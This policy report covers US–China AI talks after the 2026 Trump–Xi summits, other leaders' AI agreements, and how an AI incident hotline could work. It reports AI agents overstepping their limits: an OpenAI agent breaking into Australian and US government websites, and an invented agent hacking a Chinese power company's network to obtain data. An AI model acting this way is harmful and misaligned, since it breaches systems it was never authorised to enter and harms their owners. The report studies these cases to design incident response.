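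In *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), CBS News judged that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from growing. China has been careful not to overstate the importance of the AI talks. On 28 September, Guo was asked whether they would be enough to govern AI worldwide. He said that Beijing wanted the United Nations to be the main channel, and described the bilateral talks as one of several ways to communicate with Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

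### One technology, two names

Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound "fake". He has told US officials to use the new term in all government documents. According to Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods*, the White House said both countries had agreed to use the term for "applicable technologies".

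China's behaviour suggests that it agreed to less than that. A Chinese spokesperson said that Beijing attached importance to the American position on the name and respected Washington's choice of wording, which is a polite way to acknowledge a term without adopting it. China used "AI" throughout its list of results, Guo used it two days later, and China used it again in its readout of the Shenzhen meeting in November.

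The difference between SI and AI matters because AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds human ability in almost every field, and no such system exists. By that definition there would be no "SI incidents" to report, whereas the administration's meaning could cover something as ordinary as an OpenAI agent getting into a statistics website. The phrase "applicable technologies" makes the channel's scope even less clear, because it implies that some kinds of AI are not super intelligence but doesn't specify which.

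This is unlikely to confuse the officials who negotiated the clause, but it could confuse their successors or a duty officer who has to decide quickly whether an event qualifies. A shared definition in the channel's working rules would solve the problem, even if the two governments used different names in public.

The name can also confuse people at home. A voter who hears that two presidents discussed super intelligence may think they meant machines that outsmart humanity, when the presidents may have been talking about hackers. A member of Congress could make the opposite mistake and take a researcher's warning about superintelligence as a comment on today's chatbots.

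### Bessent's speech and the chip rule

On 10 November, nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue's purpose. He told the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York that it should guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

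This went well beyond the September texts, neither of which mentions testing, and beyond Bessent's own remarks in May, which were mainly about keeping models from non-state actors. But it was an expectation stated by one government, not an agreement, and Bessent warned in the same speech that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

If China and the US shared test methods and measured hacking ability in the same way, each government could better judge the other's warnings about a model. Britain's AISI already publishes details of its methods, which shows that a government can share them without revealing a company's secrets. Some tests are more sensitive, because a detailed test for biological weapons skills could help someone acquire those skills. Deciding what is safe to share would require technical staff from both countries, so a dialogue led by trade officials will need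 to include them.

On 16 November, six days after the speech, the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to the most advanced AI chips. The US already restricted sales of these chips to China, but Chinese companies had still been able to rent time on them in data centres elsewhere. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a less advanced chip, was still the best that Chinese companies could buy under licence, and that they had ordered few of them.

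Beijing opposed the rule and threatened countermeasures on 17 November, two days before Xi received Trump. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* notes that the Chinese readout of that meeting did not address the chip restrictions. The Chinese foreign and commerce ministries had already objected in public, so Xi may have preferred not to spoil a friendly summit with a dispute he could not settle there.

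Bessent sees the restrictions as part of safety policy, arguing that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using. If the rule works, it will slow frontier AI development in China, though neither president has been willing to agree to slow it in both countries. The rule also makes the dialogue harder, because Beijing is being asked to share information about AI risks with a government that is trying to hold back China's AI industry. The Chinese delegation made much the same complaint in Geneva in 2024.

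### Four kinds of evidence from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. There are four kinds of evidence about what they said on AI, and they are not equally reliable.

In the most formal statement, from the Chinese readout, Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to Global Times (2026). *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, covers the same passage. The readout attributes this to Xi alone, so it is not evidence that Trump agreed.

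Trump was vaguer when he spoke to NBC, saying that minimal guardrails were positive but that "we didn't get into definitions". This fits a short conversation in which both men endorsed a general idea, and suggests that they did not work out what a guardrail would require of either country.

The most specific claim came from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed on the role of humans in military decisions. He had travelled to China for the meeting and was in charge of the AI talks, so he was in a good position to know. But he was also promoting the trip's results, and he called the agreement one of its major achievements.

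The fourth kind of evidence would be a written American account. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement. VOA is the US government's international broadcaster, so it had little reason to play down an American success. Any White House readout would therefore be no better evidence of the military agreement than the Chinese one.

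Xi's line about human control doesn't confirm Bessent's account, because he had used nearly the same words in Washington in September, when nobody reported a military agreement. Beijing could easily confirm the account itself. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for their relationship, which would be an obvious place to record any such agreement.

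### How the military understanding differs from Lima

In the interview, Bessent described the agreement in three ways that differ in meaning. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times quotes all three in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

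Suppose a general orders a drone attack, and for the next twelve hours software selects every target without human approval. The attack would satisfy the last version, because a human launched the operation. It would break the first, because the software made many military decisions alone. Whether it would break the second depends on whether each strike counts as a major action.

The Lima statement has a much clearer scope. It requires human control over one decision, whether to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding appears to cover conventional forces too. This is a large extension, because armies are far more likely to use AI in a conventional war than to let it launch a nuclear missile. But the Shenzhen term "involved" is weaker than "control", since an officer who approves a computer's recommendations every few seconds is involved in each decision but doesn't really control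 it.

This worries Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. He told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. Commanders under pressure could then come to rely on the AI's advice, he said, unless the two countries clearly define which decisions humans must make. Liao supports the understanding but fears that lethal mistakes will recur until a catastrophe forces governments to act. He also notes that there are few concrete scenarios for how an AI error could start or prolong a war.

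| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Use of nuclear weapons | Major military operations, possibly all military decisions |
| Role of humans | Control | Involvement |
| Main evidence | Written White House announcement | Bessent's television interview |
| Public means of checking | None | None |

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing proposed in May that the two countries build on Lima by bringing in other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, and agreeing on more detailed controls. He thought a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic, so he wanted "red lines" that both sides could accept. The Shenzhen understanding covers a wider subject than Lima but doesn't add countries or more detailed controls.

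TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Monitoring would be hard because the satellites that can count missile silos cannot show whether a person or a program chose a target. The two militaries could still make the understanding more credible by publishing their own rules on human approval, or by discussing particular scenarios when they negotiate their memorandum on crisis communication.

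### Why neither president has agreed to slow down

Two weeks before the September summit, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and for cooperation with China. Both governments had rejected deliberate limits by the time the summit began. Trump called fears about AI a conspiracy that would help China. Chinese officials and state media dismissed Amodei's warnings as fearmongering that would help the United States, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

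Trump kept to this position after the summit. On 26 September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026). He also refused to open American technology to China. At the APEC summit in November he opposed global rules on AI, but admitted that the technology had "some bad elements" and that "we have to be careful".

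His claim before the Washington summit that China also wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" was therefore partly accurate. Neither government wanted to restrain its own developers for the other's benefit, but Beijing was asking for fewer restrictions on its access to chips.

The presidents have made commitments that both countries can keep while still racing to develop AI. Each can warn the other of an accident or exchange views without falling behind. The talks could eventually make a mutual slowdown more feasible if officials learned from them how to compare and check each other's models. Neither government has publicly named that as a goal.

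### The session planned for 27 November

The September texts promised another exchange of the SI Dialogue in or by November. UDN reported that officials had set a separate session for 27 November, eight days after the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. Some observers had taken the promised exchange to be that meeting. The two teams had been negotiating the agenda and the list of participants online and in person, again as part of the trade talks.

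It is unclear whether officials met on that date, who attended if they did, or what they agreed. The announced date is good evidence that both governments were still preparing the talks in November despite the quarrel over chips, but it is not evidence of a result. Readouts from both sides that named the same participants and next steps would be better evidence, especially if those steps included the exchange of testing methods that Bessent had described. In 2024 the two governments also agreed on a second round of AI talks, which never took place.

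## How does AI risk come up when other leaders meet?

In official texts from meetings other than those between Trump and Xi, leaders treat AI mainly as an opportunity for trade and research. The main exception is their modest promises that government testing institutes will work together. No leader is publicly known to have complained to another about a specific AI incident.

The evidence is a sample of texts from September 2025 to November 2026: US technology deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea, British readouts of Andy Burnham's talks with Trump and with the EU's Ursula von der Leyen, statements by Australia's Anthony Albanese, and a joint declaration by Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin. These texts are too few to show how often leaders raise AI risk. Other pairs of countries, such as France and India or China and Russia, may discuss it differently.

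| Kind of talk | Example | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Investment, chips and data centres | A US–UK memorandum promotes exports of "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models" | Talks stalled over trade, then partly resumed |
| Joint testing or safety research | The same memorandum gives the two countries' testing institutes shared work | Its formal start depends on the trade talks |
| Human control of weapons | Only between the US and China: Lima in 2024 and, by Scott Bessent's account, Shenzhen in 2026 | Neither country has offered a way to check |
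| Complaint about an incident | None between leaders, but Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive | Australia ordered a review |

### The Technology Prosperity Deals

The United States signed three Technology Prosperity Deals in the autumn of 2025. Trump and Keir Starmer, Burnham's predecessor, signed the first on 18 September at Chequers, the British prime minister's country house. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, signed the second in Tokyo on 28 October with a Japanese minister, Onoda Kimi. The *Joint Statement by President Trump and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi of Japan* (2025) welcomed it the same day. The third, with South Korea, followed that week.

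The British deal covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. Its text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the United Kingdom, lists eight areas of work on AI. Three are about using AI in science, for example to develop medicines or support missions to the Moon and Mars. Four are about AI policy, exports, infrastructure and workers' skills, and the eighth is about testing.

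The memorandum's part on AI does not use the words "safety" or "risk", although the part on nuclear energy supports "the highest standards of safety, security and non-proliferation". The omission is partly a matter of word choice. The Trump administration had removed "safety" from the name of its own testing institute, CAISI, three months earlier, and people who study what the most advanced models can do are often studying their dangers. Still, a British official who wanted to discuss loss of control would find little in the memorandum to cite.

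The memorandum commits no public money. Alongside it, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave announced £31 billion of investment in Britain, mostly in AI infrastructure, according to Kirkwood's *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (2026). That is about 470 times AISI's recent annual budget. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025), called the memorandum "relatively light on detail" and noted that most of the attention it received went to the investment pledges.

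Exports are just as prominent in the Asian deals. The White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025) opens its account of AI cooperation with Japan with a promise to "advance American interests" through coordinated exports. *Trump Embraces Japan and Korea AI Tech Stacks and Investment Commitments*, by the consultancy BowerGroupAsia, describes export promotion as the Trump administration's core objective in both deals. It adds that the deals align Japanese and South Korean industrial spending more closely with American aims towards China.

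| | Britain | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 18 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 | Late October 2025 |
| Work for the testing institutes | Measurement methods, standards, study of advanced models, staff exchanges | A "refocused" partnership | Alignment of standards |
| Commercial content on AI | Exports and infrastructure, with £31 billion of company pledges alongside | Coordinated exports | Coordinated exports |
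| Legally binding? | No | No | No |
| Latest known position | Under negotiation again in October 2026 | Signed | Signed |

### What the testing institutes are to do

Under the British memorandum, CAISI and AISI are to work towards best practices in measuring AI models and setting standards for them, improve their understanding of what the most advanced models can do, and exchange staff.

Shared methods of measurement would help AISI and CAISI compare the risks of different models. AISI judged Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability by how far it got through an attack on a simulated network. If CAISI used a different network, neither institute could easily tell whether a model that worried the other was more dangerous than Mythos. Staff exchanges could help in an emergency, because an engineer who has spent six months at the other institute knows whom to call there.

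But the memorandum doesn't require either institute to share test results. If CAISI found that a new American model attacks hospital networks without being asked, it could delay telling AISI or never tell it at all. The memorandum also gives AISI no right to test American models before release. When the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to withhold new models from the British testers, AISI could not cite any promise that the request had broken.

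The other two deals, with Japan and South Korea, also give CAISI a partner. The White House says CAISI is to "refocus" its partnership with Japan's AI Safety Institute, the same verb it used in *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025). The word probably signals a move away from the Biden administration's emphasis on safety and towards standards that help American companies sell abroad. CAISI is to align standards with South Korea's AI Safety Institute, according to MeriTalk's *US Signs Tech Prosperity Deals with Japan, South Korea*. The same passage includes an education programme led by Melania Trump, so testing was not the main focus.

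### A testing partnership tied to trade

The British memorandum takes effect only "alongside substantive progress" on a wider trade agreement, the Economic Prosperity Deal. That progress soon stopped, and by December 2025 the two governments were arguing over British restrictions on American farm products, Britain's online safety rules and its Digital Services Tax. The tax takes 2% of what large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users, and both Trump administrations have called it unfair to American companies.

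Talks on the technology deal restarted in early 2026, but the disputes over the tax and online safety continued. In June, when techUK (2026), a British trade body, took a group of companies to Washington, British and American officials were still discussing how to develop the deal. By late October, companies had abandoned some of the investment pledges, and Kirkwood judged the deal's revival "partial". The memorandum calls for a working group of ministers within six months of taking effect, but that period may never have begun.

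AISI and CAISI were partners before the memorandum and can keep working together without it. But the memorandum is the only leaders' text that describes their cooperation, and its formal start depends partly on farm products. A government that wants reliable warnings about dangerous models would do better to cover them in a separate agreement. The argument for combining AI cooperation with trade is that trade deals get leaders' attention, and a proposal for shared measurement methods might never have reached Trump and Starmer by itself. The US–China dialogue on AI has a similar weakness because trade negotiators run it.

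The Asian deals are not legally binding either, as McKenzie (2025) reports in *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea*. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology policy, lists *United States and Japan's memorandum of cooperation regarding Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025) as adopted. The listing confirms that both countries signed, but it does not show whether their institutes have tested anything together.

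### Burnham's two meetings on 22 September

Burnham met Trump for the first time as prime minister on 22 September 2026, at the UN General Assembly in New York. On the way there, he named AI as common ground between them, telling reporters that both men wanted to "find that point of balance" without becoming "a doom-monger about AI", according to the Otago Daily Times' *Burnham wants to show ‘connection’ with Trump*.

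Burnham and Trump took opposing public positions on AI regulation the day they met. At a breakfast with business leaders that morning, Burnham called for agreed global standards on AI. Less than an hour later, Trump used his UN speech to condemn "globalist" attempts to regulate the technology. The two governments also had to settle whether British testers would keep their early access to American models, which they were at risk of losing.

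The British readout, *PM meeting with President Trump of the United States* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), does not mention AI. It covers trade, migration, Iran, Ukraine, two disputed island territories and the imprisonment of Jimmy Lai, a British citizen. The readout of a phone call two weeks earlier, *PM call with President Trump of the United States* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), does not mention AI either.

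An omission from a readout is usually weak evidence that a topic wasn't discussed, but this one is stronger because another readout from that day mentions AI. *PM meeting with President of the European Commission Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) reports that Burnham and von der Leyen discussed initiatives on AI safety. The office published the two readouts within the same minute, so its staff clearly considered AI worth mentioning that night. If they leave AI out of only one in five readouts of meetings where it came up, a reader who initially saw an even chance that Burnham and Trump discussed AI should lower it to one in six.

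Press reports conflict on whether Burnham and Trump discussed AI at their first meeting. Calea Europeană's *Donald Trump l-a lăudat pe premierul britanic în prima întâlnire*, a Romanian article that draws on British media, reports that Burnham apparently did not raise AI during almost an hour with Trump. Downing Street repeatedly declined to confirm that he had. But a short Bulgarian report, Fakti.bg's *Burnham and Trump hold first meeting in New York* (2026), cites Reuters as reporting that they did discuss AI.

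Both accounts could be true if Trump raised AI himself. The Bulgarian report may also have confused what Burnham said before the meeting with what happened in it. The refusals to confirm are better evidence, because Burnham had made AI a theme of his trip and his staff had good reason to say he had raised it if he had. He may have decided that a first meeting was the wrong time to argue with a president who could impose tariffs. Later that day he warned the General Assembly about unconstrained AI, as Lawless (2026) reports in *Trump praises new British PM Andy Burnham but slams UK deal*.

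### Albanese's complaint

Australia had the clearest reason to complain to Washington, because an OpenAI agent had broken into its Medicare statistics website. Prime Minister Albanese, who was in New York the same week as Burnham, took the matter to Sam Altman. He told reporters that he had expressed "Australia's extreme concern" to Altman by phone, according to the transcript published by his office (*Press conference*, 2026). He objected to the delay in telling the government and to OpenAI's use of a public mailbox.

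Altman accepted the criticism, and Albanese announced the review that led to Australia's plans for a new law. The complaint was quite effective for one from a leader to a foreign company. Altman could explain what the agent had done and promise to report faster next time, but he could not make that promise on behalf of Anthropic or Google.

It is not publicly known whether Albanese raised the break-in with Trump. His opening statement to reporters does not mention the president. He also had little time to prepare such a complaint. His office had heard about the incident the previous weekend, and officials were not confident they understood it until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*. He told the public two days later.

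Trump's administration could have asked American developers to notify any foreign government whose systems their agents had entered. The US government did not own the agent, and no federal law required OpenAI to report the break-in, but the administration had persuaded OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages that summer, though no law required that either. Albanese would have been asking Trump for help with a problem the US shared, because OpenAI's agents had also got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

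Albanese did not know about the American cases when he made the Medicare breach public, according to FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing*. If officials in Washington knew about them by then, they had not told him, even though Australia and the United States share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance.

No other leader is known to have raised a specific incident with a counterpart. The closest case between governments was in Geneva in 2024, when American officials complained to Chinese officials about the misuse of AI, including by China. Burnham, like Albanese, has raised his concerns with AI companies. 10 Downing Street announced on 30 November that he had spoken to Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis two days earlier, and had pressed both on what they were seeing in their own research.

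### The three-way declaration in Shenzhen

Trump, Xi and Putin held their first three-way meeting on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Their joint declaration does not mention AI. It has four points, which a Romanian news site printed in full in Gândul's *Summitul istoric SUA–Rusia–China s-a încheiat cu o declarație comună în patru puncte* (2026). The three presidents

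1. support reform of the United Nations,
2. intend to produce and supply more refined petroleum products,
3. want the International Criminal Court, which has issued an arrest warrant for Putin, not to abuse its powers, and
4. reaffirm that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should start one, and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

AI would have fitted under the fourth point. In Lima, Biden and Xi made a statement on human control of nuclear weapons and called for caution in developing military AI, as the Slovak newspaper Pravda reported in *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia*. The three presidents could have repeated either the statement or the call. That would have brought in Russia, which has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals.

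The presidents may have done neither because Putin objected, because Trump did not want to repeat a commitment made by Biden, or because nobody suggested mentioning AI. A joint text needs every party's consent, so one reluctant government can keep a subject out. The omission is therefore weak evidence of what Xi or Trump wanted. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed during the trip that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

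The declaration has little substance on any subject. It has no timetable for the nuclear dialogue, and Putin admitted that it set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply. The Kremlin and Chinese state media published it, but the White House had released no document when Daily Sabah reported on the meeting in *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*.

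The promised dialogue could still include AI. China refuses to negotiate cuts to its arsenal of just over 600 warheads while the US and Russia each have more than 5,000. A rule that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons would not require any country to give up warheads, so it might be easier to agree on than a limit on numbers. Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi said officials from the three countries would stay in contact, which gives them an opportunity to propose such a rule.

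### Who talks about risk, and to whom?

Commerce and science take up far more of the three technology deals than risk does. In speeches, the leaders of countries without frontier companies sound much more worried. Albanese told the UN that the world needed to rein in AI, and Australia joined more than 20 countries in calling for global standards and human control. Burnham described the prospect of AI that improves itself as a "dangerous tipping point". (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American.)

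What these leaders say about AI risk seems to depend on the listener. Burnham discussed AI safety with von der Leyen and questioned company executives about it, but his office reported no such discussion with Trump. Britain and Australia depend on the United States for defence and for access to AI models. Their leaders have little leverage if Trump dismisses a complaint, and a public quarrel could lead to tariffs or the loss of that access.

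The United States and China have the leading AI developers, and neither country wants to slow them down. Yet they are the only pair in the sample with commitments on AI incidents and a reported understanding on military AI. One likely reason is that each can seriously harm the other. Trump has to care whether a Chinese model helps criminals attack American hospitals or whether a Chinese commander misreads a warning, but he can ignore an Australian complaint about a statistics website with little consequence.

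Timing may explain part of the difference. The US signed its deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea before Mythos took over a simulated company network and before agents attacked Hugging Face. Trump and Xi reached their agreements afterwards, when the danger was more obvious. A fairer comparison would use texts that the US negotiated with its allies after the summer of 2026. If Britain and the US complete a revised technology deal, it will show whether an ally can get firmer commitments, such as early access to models or a duty to share alarming test results.

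## Could a US–China channel for AI incidents work?

A direct line could help the United States and China avoid mistaking an AI accident for an attack, if officials on both sides answer it and can get the facts quickly from AI companies. It would do little about incidents nobody has noticed. Trump and Xi agreed to set up the channel in September 2026, but their governments have published almost nothing about how it will operate.

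### What the two governments have not explained

The public does not know what would justify an alert, who would receive it, what the sender would have to reveal, or what either government would do next. These questions were still open on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither of the September texts gives a start date.

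American officials have given some hints about what a channel would cover. Before the September summit, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats, as reported by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of the two governments promptly warning each other about serious incidents involving their own models. That would not clearly cover a victim asking whether an AI agent belongs to the other side, or a danger from a model built in a third country. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, a 2024 article in Lawfare, describes a scenario in which China learns that another country's AI is amassing resources on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. In that scenario, Beijing and Washington might have only minutes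 to respond together.

US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer pointed out a more basic problem during the September summit. Most governments have no AI department, so it is unclear whom a foreign official should call, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created nine days later, gives foreign governments an obvious American contact. But its head is also the director of national intelligence, so a Chinese official might hesitate to call about a failure at a Chinese laboratory.

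### What made earlier hotlines useful

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to send, decode and translate. The two governments signed an agreement in June 1963 to set up a direct line. It carried text instead of speech, so each leader could write in his own language and the other side's translators had time to work. Operators sent test messages around the clock.

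During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American ship. President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards it and used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Soviet forces could see the aircraft but not tell why they were flying. The message was useful because it was short, it explained something the other side could already observe, and someone was on duty to read it.

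In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that might detonate a nuclear weapon and start a nuclear war. Because the agreement covered unexplained incidents, a government had to give notice even before it knew the cause. AI incidents are harder to define. Possible nuclear detonations are rare and involve weapons that governments own, but break-ins to computer networks happen constantly, and the AI agents belong to companies.

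The United States and China have had direct lines since the late 1990s, with much worse results. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, report that China did not answer calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. China also left a separate defence line unused in 2022, when US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and in 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. The defence line requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, so it is nearly useless in an emergency anyway. The equipment worked in these crises, but Beijing sometimes prefers to show its anger by not answering.

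Regular meetings have done better. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend copying the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries discuss how to avoid accidents at sea and in the air. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. The militaries met under the agreement in the same week as the Shenzhen summit, gathering in Shanghai to review a year of encounters, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*. But China cancelled these meetings too after Pelosi's visit and did not resume them until 2024. Regular meetings make a channel more useful in ordinary times, but they don't guarantee it will survive a political crisis.

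### What should trigger an alert?

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found no working criteria anywhere for deciding when an AI incident needs international coordination. They propose that governments share a set of triggers but remain free to choose their own responses. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, add that a trigger works only if it is clear who has the relevant data at each stage. For example, a duty officer could not apply a rule based on the number of infected computers if only the company could count them.

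According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. Karson and Koh would also set a high threshold. The table shows how the three ideas would apply to a break-in like the one at Australia's Medicare statistics website and to an accidental attack that closes a hospital.

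| Proposed trigger | Break-in at a statistics website | Attack that closes a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access by an AI agent (Triolo) | Alert | Alert |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | No alert | Alert |
| Danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large-scale response (Karson and Koh) | No alert | Alert if the response has to be large |

The low threshold could produce too many alerts, given how many organisations OpenAI alone has had to notify. Officials who receive warnings every few days may stop reading them carefully. The high thresholds have a more serious flaw, because an agent that has entered a power company's network but has not yet damaged anything would not trigger an alert, even though a government could easily mistake the intrusion for preparation for war.

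The two governments could solve both problems by treating minor incidents differently from dangerous ones. They could exchange a written list of minor break-ins every month and call immediately about any agent found in critical infrastructure, even if it had caused no harm. Karson and Koh similarly propose three levels of use, with routine exchanges to keep the staff in practice. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both presidents.

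### Who should answer?

Karson and Koh suggest that the US State Department run the American end with technical help from CAISI. The department already hosts the US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges notices about nuclear weapons and missiles with Moscow. In China, the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, could work with the foreign ministry or take the lead. Karson and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political quarrels disrupt military contacts more easily. They would make the channel voluntary and limit it to technical facts, leaving out intelligence and arguments about blame.

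In *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Asia Society doubts that any single agency in either country is ready for such a channel. It describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who can test frontier models are not the officials with the power to act. In the US, CAISI can test models but lacks that power. Its nearest Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, does not test models itself, though some of its members do. Asia Society expects a layered arrangement to develop over at least one or two years, in which testers from the two countries talk to each other under the supervision of diplomats and national security officials.

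In an emergency, a CAISI engineer might understand a Chinese warning in ten minutes but have no power to order an American company to shut down its agent. A diplomat could reach the White House but might not know which details mattered, so both would need to be on call.

Putting trade negotiators in charge of the dialogue widens the gap further. Asia Society warns that Bessent's small Treasury staff will struggle to coordinate all the agencies that want to take part. In China, the Cyberspace Administration answers to a Communist Party commission whose members include Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. Vice Premier He Lifeng's trade team would have to pass any warning it received to officials in a different chain of command before anyone could investigate.

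### What should the officials discuss first?

In July, two months before the governments agreed on the channel, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published a proposal for Brookings that the talks start with three risks:

- AI that helps attackers break into computers,
- AI that helps people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and
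- unreliable AI, such as a model that writes defective code, causing catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure.

Officials would share how they test for and reduce these dangers. They would not bargain over chip exports, Chinese access to American models, or China's policy of releasing open-weight models. MacCarthy and Schonander want each country to adopt good safety practices because they are useful at home, without waiting for the other to do the same. They think Triolo's proposal to negotiate "red lines" is premature, but they would welcome a promise to get in touch between meetings when something urgent happens. The channel announced in September is close to the modest one they describe.

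Other proposals overlap with this list. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, recommends organising the talks around malfunctions, systemic risks and misuse by non-state actors, the categories Bengio and colleagues use. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* calls for the two countries to agree on how to define urgent safety concerns.

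Asia Society also puts cyberattacks and biological misuse first, but thinks weapons risks may be easier to discuss than hacking. Neither government wants terrorists to have such weapons, while Chinese operations against American infrastructure have made hacking a very sensitive subject. The US government also has relevant experience, since its nuclear laboratories have been testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret setting since April 2024. Starting with weapons would probably make meetings friendlier, but the known incidents of 2026 mostly involved agents getting into computers. The governments therefore cannot put off discussing hacking for long if they want the channel to be useful.

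The two papers disagree about what went wrong in Geneva in 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander say that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Asia Society says that both countries relied on generalists who lacked technical skill and authority over frontier models. Asia Society's account fits the known facts somewhat better, because policy officials also led the American side, and China sent some technical ministries, though only in supporting roles. In either case, each delegation should pair senior officials with specialists who test models.

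### An invented incident, hour by hour

The company, the incident and the times in this example are invented. Corvane, an American company, is testing an agent that forecasts demand for electricity. The agent cannot get the data it is looking for, so it breaks into the network of a power company in Fujian, the Chinese province opposite Taiwan. It creates two administrator accounts and copies some files, but doesn't interfere with the power supply.

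| Step | If all goes well | If it goes badly |
|---|---|---|
| The power company notices the intruder | 6 hours | 30 days |
| It tells the Chinese regulator | 1 hour | 1 day |
| The regulator sends a question through the channel | 2 hours | 2 days |
| US officials find out which company is responsible | 8 hours | 5 days |
| Corvane confirms it and stops the agent | 3 hours | 2 days |
| US officials approve a full reply | 4 hours | 3 days |
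| Total | 24 hours | 43 days |

The power company's staff spot the new accounts and report them within an hour, as Chinese rules require for major incidents. They trace the intruder to servers in Virginia that a spy, a criminal or an ordinary business could have rented. The regulator sends Washington the server addresses and the times of the intrusion, and asks who is responsible. It does not reveal how the staff found the intruder or what else they were protecting.

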